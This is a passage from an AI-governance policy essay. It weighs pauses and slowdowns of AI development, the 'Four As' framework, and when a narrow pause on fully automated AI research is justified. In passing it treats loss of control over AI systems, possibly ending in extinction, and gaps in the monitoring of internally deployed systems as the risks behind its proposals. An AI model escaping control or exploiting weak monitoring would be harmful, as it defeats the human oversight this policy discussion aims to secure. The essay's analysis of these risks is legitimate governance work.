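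An opponent can reply that a government with an off switch will be tempted to use it, perhaps against a company it dislikes. Any design should therefore specify who can order a halt, on what evidence and for how long. Preparation could also become a substitute for action. To avoid this, governments could set deadlines, such as completing a first joint inspection of a data centre within a year.

Others have proposed more specific ways to slow down. A September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because the technology was likely to move faster than governments. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The Institute for Progress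 points out that automated AI research, even if paced, might still bring much faster progress than today's. An agreement on pacing should therefore state a rate, because the parties may otherwise have different rates in mind.

#### The Four As

Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde of Anglia Ruskin University think that the choice between speeding up and slowing down is too blunt. The Brighter Side's *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges* summarises their paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, which divides AI governance into four problems:

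- **Action:** whether people can control what a system does
- **Access:** who may use a dangerous capability
- **Authority:** which decisions people may hand over to a system
- **Allocation:** who gets the benefits and the power, and who bears the costs

Solving one of the problems of control, access and authority does not solve the others. If engineers made lie reading perfectly controllable, legislators would still have to decide whether police may use it and whether its score may settle a case. Prakash and van der Linde therefore call a global slowdown an incomplete objective, though not a wrong one. A pause might help with control and access, but companies could still give existing models too much authority.

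Prakash and van der Linde warn that solving one problem can worsen another. Restricting a powerful model to a few approved users makes misuse harder but gives those users more power. Expensive safety rules can also concentrate power by favouring the richest companies. Prakash and van der Linde recommend minimum limits for each problem, named enforcers and scheduled reviews instead of a moratorium.

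The objection applies to anyone who offers a pause as a complete policy, but few people do. Nobody has tested the framework in practice, and it does not rank the four problems by severity. If loss of control could end in extinction, a measure that addressed only that problem would still be worth taking. The framework is more useful once a pause has begun, as a check that governments are also using the time to settle questions of access, authority and allocation.

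### When each instrument fits

Supervised research with early limits on use suits a capability that does harm mainly when people use it. Inspectors must be able to recognise the capability and reach the people who might misuse it, and mistakes should be small enough for a government to learn from them before they become disastrous. Lie reading meets these conditions, because a false accusation can ruin a life, but a court can correct it and a legislature can tighten the rule.

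A pause suits research that could do irreversible harm during development and for which no working safeguard exists. It also has to be enforceable, so inspectors must be able to recognise the work it covers, and every developer must either stop or be too far behind the frontier to matter. The participants need a reason to stop, such as a list of precautions to develop. They also need a named body to decide when they may resume, because without an agreed end a company can't tell whether it will lose six months of work or its whole business.

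Fully automated AI research comes closest to meeting the first set of conditions for a pause. The harm could begin during internal deployment, and outside evaluators are still finding gaps in the monitoring. The case is weaker on enforcement because no agreement yet binds American and Chinese developers, although only a few companies are close to full automation and they need large data centres for it. A narrow pause on that work therefore seems easier to justify than halting all frontier training, and a single country could adopt it for a few months without losing its whole lead.

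When the danger justifies a pause but nobody can yet enforce one, governments can supervise development, agree on the test result that would start a halt, and build the means to check that developers comply with the halt. Scher and colleagues expect chips to become harder to track as more of them spread around the world, so a government that may want a halt later has to start locating chips before it decides.
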